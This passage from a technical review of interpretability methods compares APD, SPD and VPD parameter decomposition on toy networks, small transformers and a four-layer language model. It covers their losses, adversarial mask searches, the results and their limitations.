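A network in superposition contains many circuits that an input doesn't use but that still add a little noise to its output. Suppose there are 1,000 such circuits, and on one input half of them add 0.01 to an output and half subtract 0.01, so the noise cancels. A search that can tune its masks to this input will keep the first half and remove the second, which changes the output by 5. Under a completely strict test, all 1,000 circuits would then count as in use, although the network barely uses any of them.

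But such a mask works only on the input the search tuned it for. On another input, each circuit's noise has a new random sign, so the same mask typically changes the output by only about 0.2. With a real flaw, like the 200 subcomponents that always push the same way, a single mask has a large effect on every input.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore want the search to find masks that do damage across many inputs. They give the example of someone who deletes the subcomponents that matter in texts about biology. This person chooses one mask for all inputs, and that mask would be very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated text. But if the decomposition were systematically wrong, the deletion could disturb many texts that have nothing to do with biology.

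In principle, the search should use the same sources for the whole dataset, but that would take too much computation. To evaluate a decomposition, the researchers restart the search on each batch and use one set of sources for all the texts in it. Training uses a method that needs less computation, in which each of the 64 places in a batch has its own sources at each of 512 text positions. These sources carry over to the next batch, where a different text fills each place, and the search updates them three times per batch.

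The carry-over limits how closely the training masks can fit a single text. The optimiser typically moves a source by at most about 0.01 per update, so going from 0 to 1 takes around 100 updates, during which more than 30 texts pass through the same place. The scheme only approximates a shared mask. The researchers call it efficient but not principled, because the sources could also get stuck at masks that are no longer the worst. They therefore evaluate with new ones.

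They have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking which ablations people will actually perform, and on which inputs, and requiring that the decomposition be unlikely to fail on those. By that standard, a decomposition could be good enough for one kind of editing but not for another. They also concede that the noisy circuits are slightly involved in the output. A description without these circuits is mostly faithful, and they accept the inaccuracy because the description is much shorter.

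### The five VPD losses

VPD's total loss has these terms, with the weights that the researchers used for the 67-million-parameter language model:

| Loss | Weight | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | 0.5 | Changes in the output under the worst masks found |
| Random reconstruction | 0.5 | Changes in the output under random masks |
| Importance | 0.0002 | High scores |
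| Frequency | 0.0001 | Subcomponents that many inputs use |
| Δ penalty | 10,000,000 | Differences between the subcomponents' sum and the weights |

Both reconstruction losses use the KL divergence between the masked network's predictions and the target network's. VPD keeps the random one because it prevents training from stalling early on, and because a decomposition trained only on worst cases might do badly on average cases. It also replaces SPD's separate layerwise loss, which would take 24 extra forward passes per step for a model with 24 matrices. VPD picks a random number of matrices at each text position and masks only those, so one pass can cover anything from a single matrix to all of them.

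The importance loss has the same form as in SPD, averaged over text positions, but the exponent p falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. A score of 0.1 therefore adds 0.01 to the sum at the start and about 0.4 at the end. The loss is easier to optimise when p is high. As p falls, the loss comes closer to counting the subcomponents in use and pushes small scores strongly towards zero.

Each matrix W_l has a Δ-component, W_l − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ, which is added to the subcomponents so that they sum exactly to W_l. Its score is always 0, so both random and adversarial masks can remove it entirely. In theory, the reconstruction losses should keep anything important out of the Δ-components, but those losses never reach zero, and a Δ-component can have a high rank, which lets it hide a complicated computation. The Δ penalty, the mean square of their entries, keeps them small. VPD also starts with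 400 steps that train the subcomponents on this penalty alone.

The penalty has a very large weight to make up for how small the entries are. At the end of training their mean square was 0.0000024, which, multiplied by the weight, contributed 24 of the total loss of 24.6. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the exact weight of this penalty matters little. The weight on the importance loss, by contrast, is among the hardest settings to get right, since too high a value ruins the reconstruction and too low a value leaves too many subcomponents in use.

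### The three methods compared

| | APD | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it decides what an input uses | Gradient attributions and batch top-k | Learned scores, tested with random masks | Learned scores, tested with random and adversarial masks |
| What the ablated network must match | The final output, and hidden activations in some experiments | The final output, with all matrices masked and with one masked at a time | The final output, with random subsets of matrices masked |
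| How it keeps components simple | A penalty on singular values | Rank-one subcomponents | Rank-one subcomponents and the frequency penalty |
| How it enforces the sum | A penalty | A penalty | Δ-components and a penalty |
| What it stores | A copy of all the weights per component | Two vectors and a tiny auxiliary network per subcomponent | Two vectors per subcomponent and one large auxiliary network |
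| Forward passes per step | 2, plus a backward pass for every output | 2, plus one for every matrix | 5, of which 3 are for the adversarial search |

Whether a subcomponent matters can depend on what happens in later layers, which can't be determined from its own dot product. VPD therefore replaces SPD's many tiny auxiliary networks with one large transformer that receives the activations entering all 24 matrices and predicts all 38,912 scores together. The transformer can also use later parts of the text, because a subcomponent's effect at one position may matter only for a prediction several words later.

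Based on the dimensions in the VPD paper, the auxiliary transformer has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the target model. The decomposition ran on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the target model. If computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, training the auxiliary transformer took about twice as much computation as training the target model, before counting the masked forward passes.

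## Results on small networks with known mechanisms

Researchers can check a decomposition directly only if they already know the right one. Braun and colleagues therefore tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew, and Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on most of the same networks. If a method fails on one of these networks, something is wrong with the method or its settings. Success is weaker evidence, because the researchers could adjust the settings until the expected components appeared.

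The mechanisms are also less certain than "known" suggests. Only one of these networks has handwritten weights. The others were trained with gradient descent, and the researchers inferred their mechanisms from the task and the weights. This inference is convincing for the toy model of superposition, but it was probably partly wrong for a network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

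### The columns of the toy model of superposition

This model compresses its input features into fewer hidden dimensions with a matrix W, and each column of W should be one component, as in the hand-worked pentagon. The researchers used one version with 5 features in 2 dimensions and another with 40 features in 10. For each column of W, they found the component whose corresponding column pointed most nearly in the same direction. They recorded the cosine similarity between the two columns, and the length of the component's column divided by the length of the true one. A perfect decomposition scores 1 on both. These are the averages over all columns:

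| Network | APD, direction | APD, length | SPD, direction | SPD, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD's components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, but they were 10.7 and 6.5 per cent too short. Braun and colleagues attribute this shrinkage to the conflict between output matching and the simplicity loss, and they suspect that interference makes it worse. For example, when features 1 and 3 of the pentagon occur together, their components can supply some of the false reading for feature 2 if each contains a little of column 2. The components still added up to W, so any part of a column missing from its own component had to be in the others.

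Neither score shows whether a component also contains other columns. A single component equal to the whole of W would score 1 on both. For five features, plots of the individual components rule this out by showing one column in each. The result for the larger version is less certain, because inputs had two active features on average but k was 1. When k is too small, training favours components that handle two features, and these scores would not reveal them, although a heavy simplicity penalty discouraged such components.

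SPD almost eliminated the shrinkage. Of the 20 subcomponents available in the smaller version, five each learned one column and the other 15 became negligibly small. The scores are also more informative for SPD, because each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, whose columns all lie along one line. No two columns of the pentagon lie along the same line, so a subcomponent can match only one of them exactly.

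The two methods ran under different conditions. For the smaller version, SPD trained on about four times as many inputs (40,000 batches of 4,096, compared with 20,000 batches of 2,048). But SPD would probably cause less shrinkage even under identical conditions, because its penalty acts on the importance scores and not on the weights.

### An identity matrix in the middle

Bushnaq and colleagues also tested a variant with an identity matrix between the compression and the recovery. This matrix copies the hidden activations unchanged:

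```
output = ReLU(WᵀIWx + b)
```

The variant tests the claim that parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting. If the claim holds, SPD should find only two subcomponents in the smaller network's identity matrix, because the matrix has rank two.

Five subcomponents, one along each direction of the pentagon, could also add up to the identity matrix, but only if each copied its direction at 40 per cent strength. Fully copying an input with a single feature would then require several of them. Two perpendicular subcomponents are enough for any input, so the importance loss favours that solution.

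SPD found two subcomponents of non-negligible size in the identity matrix of the smaller network and ten in the larger one. It also recovered the columns of W, with average lengths of 0.992 and 1.031 times the true ones. Bushnaq and colleagues report that APD failed on this network. The result supports the argument about splitting in the case where that argument is strongest, a purely linear step that every input uses in the same way.

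### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

The next network seems to compute more functions than it has neurons, which Braun and colleagues call compressed computation. It receives 100 numbers, each of which has a 0.01 probability of being nonzero. When nonzero, a number can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. For each input xᵢ, the network should output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ).

A fixed random matrix gives each input its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads from the stream through an input matrix and adds its results back through an output matrix. The transpose of the random matrix then reads off the 100 outputs. The stream already carries each xᵢ to its output, so the neurons only have to compute the ReLU part.

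The trained network used several shared neurons for each of the 100 functions and computed them all about equally well, but none exactly. For example, when input 42 was 1 and the rest were 0, it output about 1.6 instead of 2. Its error was still lower than that of an obvious solution, which is to give 50 of the functions one neuron each and ignore the other 50.

The researchers measured each neuron's contribution to a function by multiplying how strongly the function's input affects the neuron by how strongly the neuron affects the function's output. They ran APD with 130 components on the input and output matrices. For each of the 100 functions, they found a component that used the same neurons as the target network, though the neurons' contributions were again somewhat too small.

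The researchers also tested whether components could be removed when an input didn't need them. In each run they removed half of the components at random (50, presumably not counting dead ones). One set of runs always kept the components for the active inputs, and the other always removed them. With input 42 set to 1, removing only unrelated components barely changed the shape of the output, while also removing component 42 changed it a lot. The same difference appeared across inputs drawn from the training data. This directly tests the strict definition of an inactive component, but only for random, complete removals.

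The errors in each set of runs had two peaks instead of the expected one. Braun and colleagues attribute this to some components that had mostly specialised in one function but also compute part of another. Suppose component 7 also computes some of function 42. When input 42 is active, runs that keep component 42 have low error if they also keep component 7 and high error if they remove it. In runs that remove component 42, keeping component 7 reduces the error.

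### Splitting and merging as k changes

With k at 1.28, the value chosen to prevent mergers, APD matched the target network closely on every feature. When the researchers allowed only one component per input and tested inputs with a single active feature, the error became large for a sizeable minority of features. Those features also tended to use more components under the original setting, so APD had divided their functions among several components.

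Training with k set to 1 reduced the number of such features, but more components then computed two functions in full. Neither value of k gave one component per function throughout.

Braun and colleagues report that limiting each component to rank one in each layer largely solved the problem in a two-layer version of the network. A rank-one component can't hold two complete functions, so they could lower k without causing mergers. With k at 1.28, the splitting almost disappeared. SPD later used rank-one subcomponents.

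### One output matrix and two answers

SPD also found one subcomponent of the input matrix for each function. With a single input set to 0.75, only the corresponding subcomponent had a high importance score, and its connections to the neurons closely matched the target network's. Bushnaq and colleagues report no sign in SPD's scores of the secondary roles that produced the two peaks. The count of 100 is weak evidence, because this run had exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix and could not have found more. Later runs on deeper networks had hundreds of extra subcomponents and still found one per function.

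APD divided the output matrix into about 100 parts, one per function, whereas SPD left it whole, as the single component of rank 50 described earlier. Bushnaq and colleagues had not known which result to expect, but they now think that SPD's is correct and that a poor choice of k caused APD's.

The output matrix has no nonlinearity after it, which supports describing it with 50 subcomponents. Suppose the matrix had one part per function and only input 42 were active. The neurons that fire also serve other functions, so the parts for those functions would respond too and add small errors to their outputs. The ReLU removes such errors in the pentagon example, but nothing removes them here. Switching off those parts would therefore change the final output, so they all count as in use under the strict definition. If every input uses the whole matrix, 50 subcomponents describe it more compactly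 than 100.

APD could hardly have found this answer with k at 1.28, because the correct decomposition would use an average of 1.63 components per input. It would use one component for each active feature, which averages one per input, plus the output matrix whenever at least one feature is active, which is true of about 63 per cent of inputs. Braun and colleagues had chosen k on the assumption that each function was one component, which made a different result very unlikely. The simplicity loss would also have heavily penalised a component of rank 50.

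SPD's result also depends on a setting, the weight of its importance loss. When the weight was too low, one input activated many subcomponents of the input matrix. When it was too high, the output matrix split into roughly one subcomponent per feature, much as in APD. But in that case the importance scores of the needed subcomponents fell far below 1 and the reconstruction errors rose, so researchers could have noticed the problem without knowing the correct decomposition.

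SPD's decomposition identifies what the neurons take as input for each function, but it leaves the output matrix unsplit, so it doesn't explain how 50 shared neurons produce 100 separate outputs.

### Mechanisms in several layers

To test whether the methods can find mechanisms that span layers, Braun and colleagues divided the 50 neurons between two layers of 25. APD, now with 200 components, found components that used the right neurons in both layers. Removing half of the components had effects similar to those in the one-layer network. But more components computed two functions, and k caused the same kind of splitting as before.

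SPD divided the input matrices of the two-layer network into pieces for the 100 functions, and it treated both output matrices as one component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues also tried SPD on a three-layer network with 51 neurons and 102 functions. APD had difficulty with more than two layers, but SPD produced pieces for all 102 functions, along with one component of rank 51 that covered the three output matrices.

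SPD had some defects on the deeper networks. The results depended on the random starting values. In the two-layer network, the neurons' contributions were systematically slightly larger than in the target network. Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain this and did not see it with one or three layers. Their published training logs, *SPD paper report*, show that many importance scores in the three-layer network stayed slightly above 0. The subcomponents with these scores had little influence on the output, so counting every score above 0 would overstate how many subcomponents the network uses.

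The hand-coded network is the only one whose mechanisms are certain. It takes a number x between 0 and 5 and four control bits, each on with probability 0.05. Each bit switches on one function of x, a random mixture of a sine and a cosine, and the network outputs the sum of the functions that are on. A separate group of ten ReLU neurons, usually spread across both layers, approximates each function with straight segments. APD should therefore divide the weights into four components.

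The published decomposition came close to this, and its outputs matched the target network's almost perfectly. But besides the misplaced output weights mentioned earlier, it contained weights that the target network doesn't have. Braun and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example from many runs with different numbers of layers and functions. Small changes in the settings made the results diverge widely. They suspect that APD has more trouble with hand-coded weights than with trained ones.

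That may be so, but accurate outputs alone are still poor evidence that a decomposition is right. Even the selected run combined nearly perfect outputs with misplaced weights. This happened although the network has no neurons that work for several functions, which ought to make it easier to decompose, and although APD had the exact number of components it needed. Bushnaq and colleagues did not test SPD on this network.

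### Sensitivity to settings

Braun and colleagues often needed extensive tuning before APD found the right components. The weights of the losses mattered most and k somewhat less, while the batch size, the number of steps and the learning-rate schedule had little influence. These are the main settings for each network:

| Network | Active features per input | APD: k | APD: output-matching weight | APD: simplicity weight | SPD: importance weight |
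|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.25 | 0.211 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.003 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 2 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.0001 |
| 100 functions, one layer | 1 | 1.28 | 1 | 10 | 0.00001 |
| 100 functions, two layers | 1 | 1.28 | 2 | 7 | 0.00001 |
| 102 functions, three layers | 1.02 | – | – | – | 0.000005 |
| Hand-coded, four functions | 0.2 | 0.2217 | 5 | 5 | – |

APD has three difficult settings in this table and SPD has one. The weights of SPD's reconstruction losses stayed at 1 throughout. Bushnaq and colleagues report that SPD needed less tuning than APD and that its results on the toy model of superposition were robust to different random starting values.

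SPD's remaining setting still varied by a factor of 600 between networks. Part of this range probably comes from averaging the squared error over more outputs, which makes each error count for less. The exponent in the importance loss also changed, from 1 in the smallest network to 2 in the others. Neither paper reports what share of the settings tried gave the right components, so the claim that SPD is easier to tune is based on the researchers' experience with both methods. The claim is plausible because SPD succeeded on two kinds of network where APD had failed or struggled.

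Braun and colleagues had less trouble tuning settings for their larger toy networks. They suspect that the smallest ones are unusually hard because so many features interfere in so few dimensions. If so, a method may be easier to tune for larger networks than for toy ones.

### Does the network compute in superposition?

The network with 100 functions was supposed to show that parameter decomposition can separate computations that share neurons. Braun and colleagues suspected from the start that the network's solution depended less on sparse inputs than theory predicts, so they avoided the established term "computation in superposition".

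Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the network's advantage to an accident of its design. Stefan Heimersheim, one of the authors of the APD paper, supervised the work. The accident lies in the random directions that carry the inputs through the residual stream. These are not exactly perpendicular, so each input leaks slightly into the outputs of the other 99. In 1,000 dimensions the leaks are typically about 3 per cent of the input. To produce the correct outputs, the neurons have to cancel them, so their real task is to compute

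```
ReLU(x) + Mx
```

where M, the mixing matrix, contains the corrections for the leaks.

If an active input is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the average of ReLU(x)² is 1/6, so a network that computes half of the functions exactly and leaves out the rest has an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, per active input. The trained network reached about 0.06. If it did so by sharing neurons efficiently among the ReLU functions, it should still beat this baseline without the mixing matrix.

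Bhagat and colleagues removed the residual stream and trained a simpler network directly on the formula above. This network reproduced the original results. Replacing M with a random symmetric matrix gave almost the same error. When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline. As they increased the size of M from zero, the error at first fell almost linearly, and it rose again only when M became large.

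The solution itself relies on the mixing matrix, so the matrix does more than help training find it. When a network was trained with the matrix and then trained further without it, the error immediately rose to the baseline or above.

The researchers did not fully work out what the network does. The neurons' read and write directions lay mostly in a 50-dimensional space that the mixing matrix M determines, and the product of the input and output matrices resembled M with a constant added to its diagonal. This suggests that the network uses its 50 neurons for the 50 directions where M makes them most useful. If M were zero, no direction would be better than any other, and 50 neurons could cover only half of the directions.

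The finding weakens the evidence for APD and SPD. The results on this network don't show that either method can separate many nonlinear functions computed in superposition, because the network probably doesn't compute them that way. The right decomposition is also uncertain, since nobody has fully explained the network. The results on the toy model of superposition are unaffected, but that model only stores features in superposition and recovers them.

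The measurements on the larger network still show that the components add up to its weights and that removing unrelated ones does little harm. But the division of the input matrix by function is not strong evidence about how the network computes. The 100 random directions fit into 1,000 dimensions without superposition, so 100 rank-one pieces can each read one input without interference. Because inputs are rarely active together, such a division uses very few pieces at a time, whatever the neurons do next. SPD's success shows that its training can find those directions, which is a useful but more modest result.

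A July 2026 post, *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, describes a better test. It removes the residual connection and trains the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square, following a suggestion by Bushnaq. The fourth power penalises large errors much more. Suppose a network can either compute one function exactly and make an error of 1 on another, or make an error of 0.75 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 and 1.125, so the squared loss favours getting only one function right. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.63, which favours spreading the error across both.

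With this change, the network learned all 100 functions about equally well without help from a mixing matrix. Each input switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, and the output matrix identifies the input from the set. The post tests this explanation by rebuilding the network from the sets and three numbers: one weight for connections to neurons in an input's set, another for connections to all other neurons, and a scale for the output matrix. The rebuilt network's error is only 13 per cent higher than the trained network's.

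The post lists testing parameter decomposition on this network as future work. No nonlinearity follows this network's output matrix either, so SPD should again leave that matrix whole and split only the input matrix, into one subcomponent for each set of neurons.

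## Results on transformers and a small language model

The toy networks above have no attention layers and take one list of numbers at a time, whereas a language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* and tried it on a toy transformer and on GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

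### Scores that depend on the rest of the text

SPD's auxiliary networks process one position in a text at a time, so they have to give a subcomponent the same score at two positions with the same activations, even if one position matters more than the other. Christensen and Smith give the example of a phrase about a river bank and a bank manager, where the second "bank" probably matters more than the first for interpreting "manager". The problem is worst for an attention layer's value and output matrices, because a head can attend to one of two identical tokens and not the other.

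The solution is a small single-head attention layer, which combines information from the whole sequence before the auxiliary networks compute their scores. Adding this layer slowed training from 9 steps per second to 6 on sequences of 1,024 tokens. VPD later used a large auxiliary transformer to do the same for all the matrices together.

Christensen and Smith also added a loss that sets each mask to its importance score, with no random part, because this gives a less noisy training signal. Bushnaq and colleagues deliberately leave this loss out of VPD. They report that training on it makes almost perfect reconstruction trivial, even if the subcomponents capture no more of the target network's computation. The loss tests only one combination of masks, much as the weak definition of an inactive component does.

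### An induction head

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that came after it. Christensen and Smith built a task that requires one. In a sequence of 64 tokens, a special token S appears once at a random place and again at the end, and the model has to predict the token that followed the first S. In the shorter sequence K, T, S, M, B, R, S, the answer would be M.

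The model has two attention layers with one head each, no MLPs, and activations of only 16 dimensions. It solves the task in two steps. In the first layer, the token M attends to the S before it and stores the information that it follows an S. In the second layer, the final S attends to the token that stores this information and copies that token's identity.

SPD had 100 subcomponents available for each matrix and used very few of them:

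| Matrix | Subcomponents ever used | Where they are needed | Average number needed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer query | 1 | M | 1 |
| First-layer key | 1 | First S | 1 |
| First-layer value | 1 | First S | 1 |
| Second-layer query | 1 | Final S | 1 |
| Second-layer key | 1 | M | 1 |
| Second-layer value | 11 | M | 5.05 |

This matches the expected two steps almost exactly, except that the first-layer key subcomponent is also somewhat active at unrelated positions. Christensen and Smith think the second-layer value matrix needs more subcomponents because it has to carry the identity of M, which could be any of 128 tokens, and a single direction can't distinguish that many tokens.

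They also investigated how M attends to the S before it. The first-layer key matrix makes each token's key resemble the next position. Removing the positional information from M's query reduced its attention to S from 1.0 to 0.09.

The baseline used SVD and repeatedly removed the smallest singular value from whichever matrix the removal harmed least. SPD matched the model's outputs with fewer pieces than this baseline. With every mask set to its importance score, the outputs diverged from the original by only 0.0001, but the first layer's attention pattern diverged by 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second. The first-layer divergence is probably harmless, because most positions in that layer have no effect on the answer and a head whose query subcomponents are all off spreads its attention evenly.

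The result is good evidence that SPD can work on attention layers, because the task is hard to solve any other way. Christensen and Smith acknowledge that the true mechanisms of even small transformers are difficult to establish, and that most of their evidence comes from ablations.

### Two facts in GPT-2 small

The GPT-2 small experiment used a dataset of two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The model correctly predicts the last word of each. The auxiliary networks again processed one position at a time.

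SPD found 96 active subcomponents over the two sentences, which Christensen and Smith describe as a 99 per cent reduction in size from the whole model. They caution that this count leaves out some computation, because an attention head still averages over earlier positions when all its query and key subcomponents are off.

Three of the subcomponents were in the first MLP layer and seemed specific to one athlete. One was active on "obe" (the tokeniser splits "Kobe"), one on "Bryant" and one on "Woods". To test them, Christensen and Smith returned to the original weights and removed whatever lay along each subcomponent's read and write directions:

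```
W  →  W − (ûᵀWv̂) ûv̂ᵀ
```

Here û and v̂ are the subcomponent's two vectors, scaled to length 1. Removing the "Woods" direction made the model much less likely to predict "golf". For Bryant, removing both directions had the largest effect, perhaps because "Kobe" alone suggests basketball, whereas "Tiger" is not usually a name. The edits had much less effect on 100 other factual sentences written by GPT-5. The model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when prompted for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit removed the association only from name to sport.

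Because this test changes the original network, it shows that the network uses these directions. It is less clear whether they store the fact about the sport. The "Woods" subcomponent might only help the model recognise the name, with a later layer supplying the sport. Testing other facts about Woods, such as his nationality, would help distinguish these explanations.

Christensen and Smith suggest that some facts originate in the first MLP layer, whereas earlier research had suggested layers nearer the middle. They argue that being able to edit a fact in a layer doesn't show that the layer stores it. When they deleted the whole MLP layer in which editing the Bryant fact worked best, the model still predicted "basketball". The model therefore doesn't need that layer to make the prediction, but the layer could still store the fact if it is stored in more than one place. They couldn't run the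 same test on the first MLP layer because the model stops working without it.

### New computation in unused weights

Two sentences use only a small part of GPT-2 small, and Christensen and Smith warn that training can then put new computation into the unused weights. If the only sentence were the one about Woods, a few rank-one pieces in the last layer could write "golf" directly to the output. The importance scores in all the other layers could then fall to zero, and the decomposition would look extremely sparse without describing anything the original network does. Christensen and Smith often saw a milder form of this, in which the last layer kept more active subcomponents than necessary so that the other layers could have very few.

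The sum condition doesn't prevent this, because other subcomponents can contain the opposite weights. Random masks can miss it too. Suppose a new piece writes "golf" with strength 2, and 700 unused subcomponents each cancel 1/700 of it. Random masks keep about half of the cancelling weights, so the new piece acts with a strength of 1, give or take about 0.02, in nearly every masked run, compared with 0 in the original network.

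To discourage such inventions, Christensen and Smith added losses that mask a random subset of the layers and keep the original weights in the others. If the last layer is left intact, the new piece is cancelled completely, and the masked earlier layers have to supply the input the original last layer requires. If only the last layer is masked, the new piece adds to the signal the original mechanism already provides, and the prediction is again wrong. They gave these losses 100 times the weight of the ordinary reconstruction losses. VPD masks random subsets of matrices, which has a similar effect.

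A larger dataset also reduces the risk of invented mechanisms, since they would disturb predictions on other texts. The risk is therefore greatest when researchers decompose a network on only a few inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues note that earlier applications of SPD, including this one, did not measure how much adversarial masks change the output, so nobody knows how much invented computation remained in the GPT-2 decomposition.

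### The subcomponents of a four-layer model

For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues trained their own target model on text from the Pile, a large public collection. The model has 768-dimensional activations between layers, six attention heads per layer and MLPs with 3,072 neurons. They decomposed 24 matrices: the query, key, value and output matrices of each attention layer and the two matrices of each MLP. They left out the embedding matrix, which converts tokens to vectors at the start and vectors to token scores at the end. The decomposition therefore covers about 28 million of the 67 million parameters, according to their forum announcement, *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

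They count a subcomponent as alive if its average importance score at the end of training is above 0.000001, and as needed at a position if its score there is above 0:

| Layer | Available | Alive | Needed per token position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

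An average position needs 205 subcomponents, or 2.1 per cent of those alive. For comparison, each of the 24 matrices has a rank of up to 768, so an SVD of all of them could have as many as 18,432 pieces.

The decomposition also implies that the model barely uses large parts of some matrices. In the second layer, only 15 subcomponents of the query matrix and 48 of the key matrix are alive. Fifteen rank-one subcomponents add up to a matrix of rank 15 at most, but the full 768-by-768 query matrix almost certainly has a much higher rank. The rest of the matrix must be in the dead subcomponents and the Δ-component, and VPD treats both as unnecessary on practically every input. That may be right, but it makes the decomposition depend heavily on the tests of what can be removed.

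Subcomponents also differ greatly in how often the model needs them, which the average of 205 doesn't show. A reader of the announcement asked whether the method relies on components mattering for only a few tokens, worried that the circuits most important to interpret, such as those behind deceptive behaviour, might be active much of the time. One of the researchers replied that VPD had found two attention subcomponents that the model uses on nearly every token, but conceded that it would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if they were all active at every position.

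### How much of the model's performance remains

The standard measure of a language model's performance is its cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The target model's loss on held-out text is 2.71, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 6.7 per cent. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the loss again with different masks, leaving out the Δ-components each time:

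| Masks | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None (the target model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random, between the score and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| On if the score is above 0, otherwise off | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| On if the score is above 0.1, otherwise off | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Equal to the score | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| On if the score is above 0.5, otherwise off | 3.02 | 8.0% |

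The second row shows that the subcomponents nearly add up to the original weights. The fourth row is the most natural test of a sparse explanation, because it keeps only the roughly 205 subcomponents that VPD classifies as necessary. The loss then rises by 0.23, and the typical probability of the correct token falls from 6.7 to 5.3 per cent.

Random masks do less damage than removing every unneeded subcomponent, because they leave those subcomponents on at half strength on average. Some of those subcomponents evidently contribute slightly to the output. Also removing the subcomponents with scores between 0 and 0.1 increases the loss by only 0.01, so these contribute very little.

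"Pretraining compute recovered" is the share of its total training compute that the target model had used when its loss matched the decomposed model's. With only the necessary subcomponents, the decomposed model performs as well as the target model did after about 12,000 of its 100,000 training steps.

These percentages look much worse than the losses because a model improves quickly at first and then very slowly. The last 18 per cent of the computation lowered the target model's loss by only about 0.01. It trained on about 52 billion tokens, nearly 800 per parameter. If the researchers had stopped earlier, the same increase in loss would probably have given a higher percentage.

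This makes comparisons between models unreliable. Bushnaq and colleagues found only one other published figure, 10 per cent for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD's 8 to 27 per cent compares well, particularly because it applies to every layer at once. But the two target models differ enormously in size, and the researchers warn that the comparison assumes both used their training computation about equally efficiently.

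The loss can also understate how much the predictions change, because it depends only on the probability of the correct next token, and improvements on some tokens can offset damage on others. Random masks on all the matrices raised the loss by only 0.13, but the KL divergence, which accounts for every possible token, was 0.24 even when random masks covered only a random subset of the matrices.

VPD's masked model reproduces the target's hidden activations almost as well as if it had been trained to, although VPD doesn't train it for this. The mean squared error on these activations under random masks was 0.41, compared with 0.33 in a run that trained on this error directly. The masked model therefore doesn't seem to compute its outputs in a completely different way from the target.

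### What adversarial masks can do

To test the decomposition against the strict definition of an inactive component, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the search for damaging masks on a batch of 128 texts, each 512 tokens long:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the target model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

At 20 steps, the masked model is clearly worse than with random masks, but the text it generates is not entirely nonsensical. At 160 steps, its predictions are useless. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, and the masked model does much worse than that because it gives high probability to the wrong tokens.

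The decomposition is not mechanistically faithful by the strict definition, because some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents are essential to the output. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the decomposition is not robust to 160 steps.

Harmless noise from unused circuits, the researchers' reason for not demanding complete robustness, probably doesn't explain a divergence of 25, because the search had to use the same masks for all 128 texts. In the earlier example of 1,000 noisy circuits, masks shared by 128 inputs would shift the output by only about 0.35 on average, compared with 5 for masks tuned to one input. This calculation isn't conclusive, because errors can grow as they pass through several layers, but it suggests that the search found systematic flaws. The researchers also suspect that a substantially more robust decomposition is possible.

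The damaging masks are hard to find by chance, so people who only remove subcomponents at random, or a few at a time, may never encounter one. It is more doubtful whether explanations of single inputs can be combined into explanations of whole behaviours, which was the reason for wanting mechanistic faithfulness. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether the present decomposition is robust enough for that. The announcement, however, describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about".

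Adversarial training helped. A second decomposition, trained with the same settings but without the adversarial loss, performed much worse when the unneeded subcomponents were almost completely off. Random masks almost never test this case because, with thousands of unneeded subcomponents, the values in a random mask always average very close to one half. A decomposition trained only on random masks can therefore come to depend on about half of the unneeded weights being present.

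The search during training was still weaker than a new search in the final evaluation. Masks carried over from batch to batch gave a divergence of 0.57 at the end of training, while masks from the new search gave 0.93. More thorough searches during training might close some of this gap, but each extra step requires another pass through the model.

### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer transcoders and with cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads from one layer but can write to the outputs of several. They replaced all four MLP layers of the target model at once and measured how much the cross-entropy loss increased for a given number of active pieces.

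A latent and a subcomponent are different kinds of object, so the researchers counted the active pieces in three ways:

- **Per module.** This counts the active latents in each transcoder, or the active subcomponents in each weight matrix.
- **Per MLP layer.** VPD has to count subcomponents from both of the layer's matrices, and a cross-layer transcoder has to count latents from earlier layers that write to this one.
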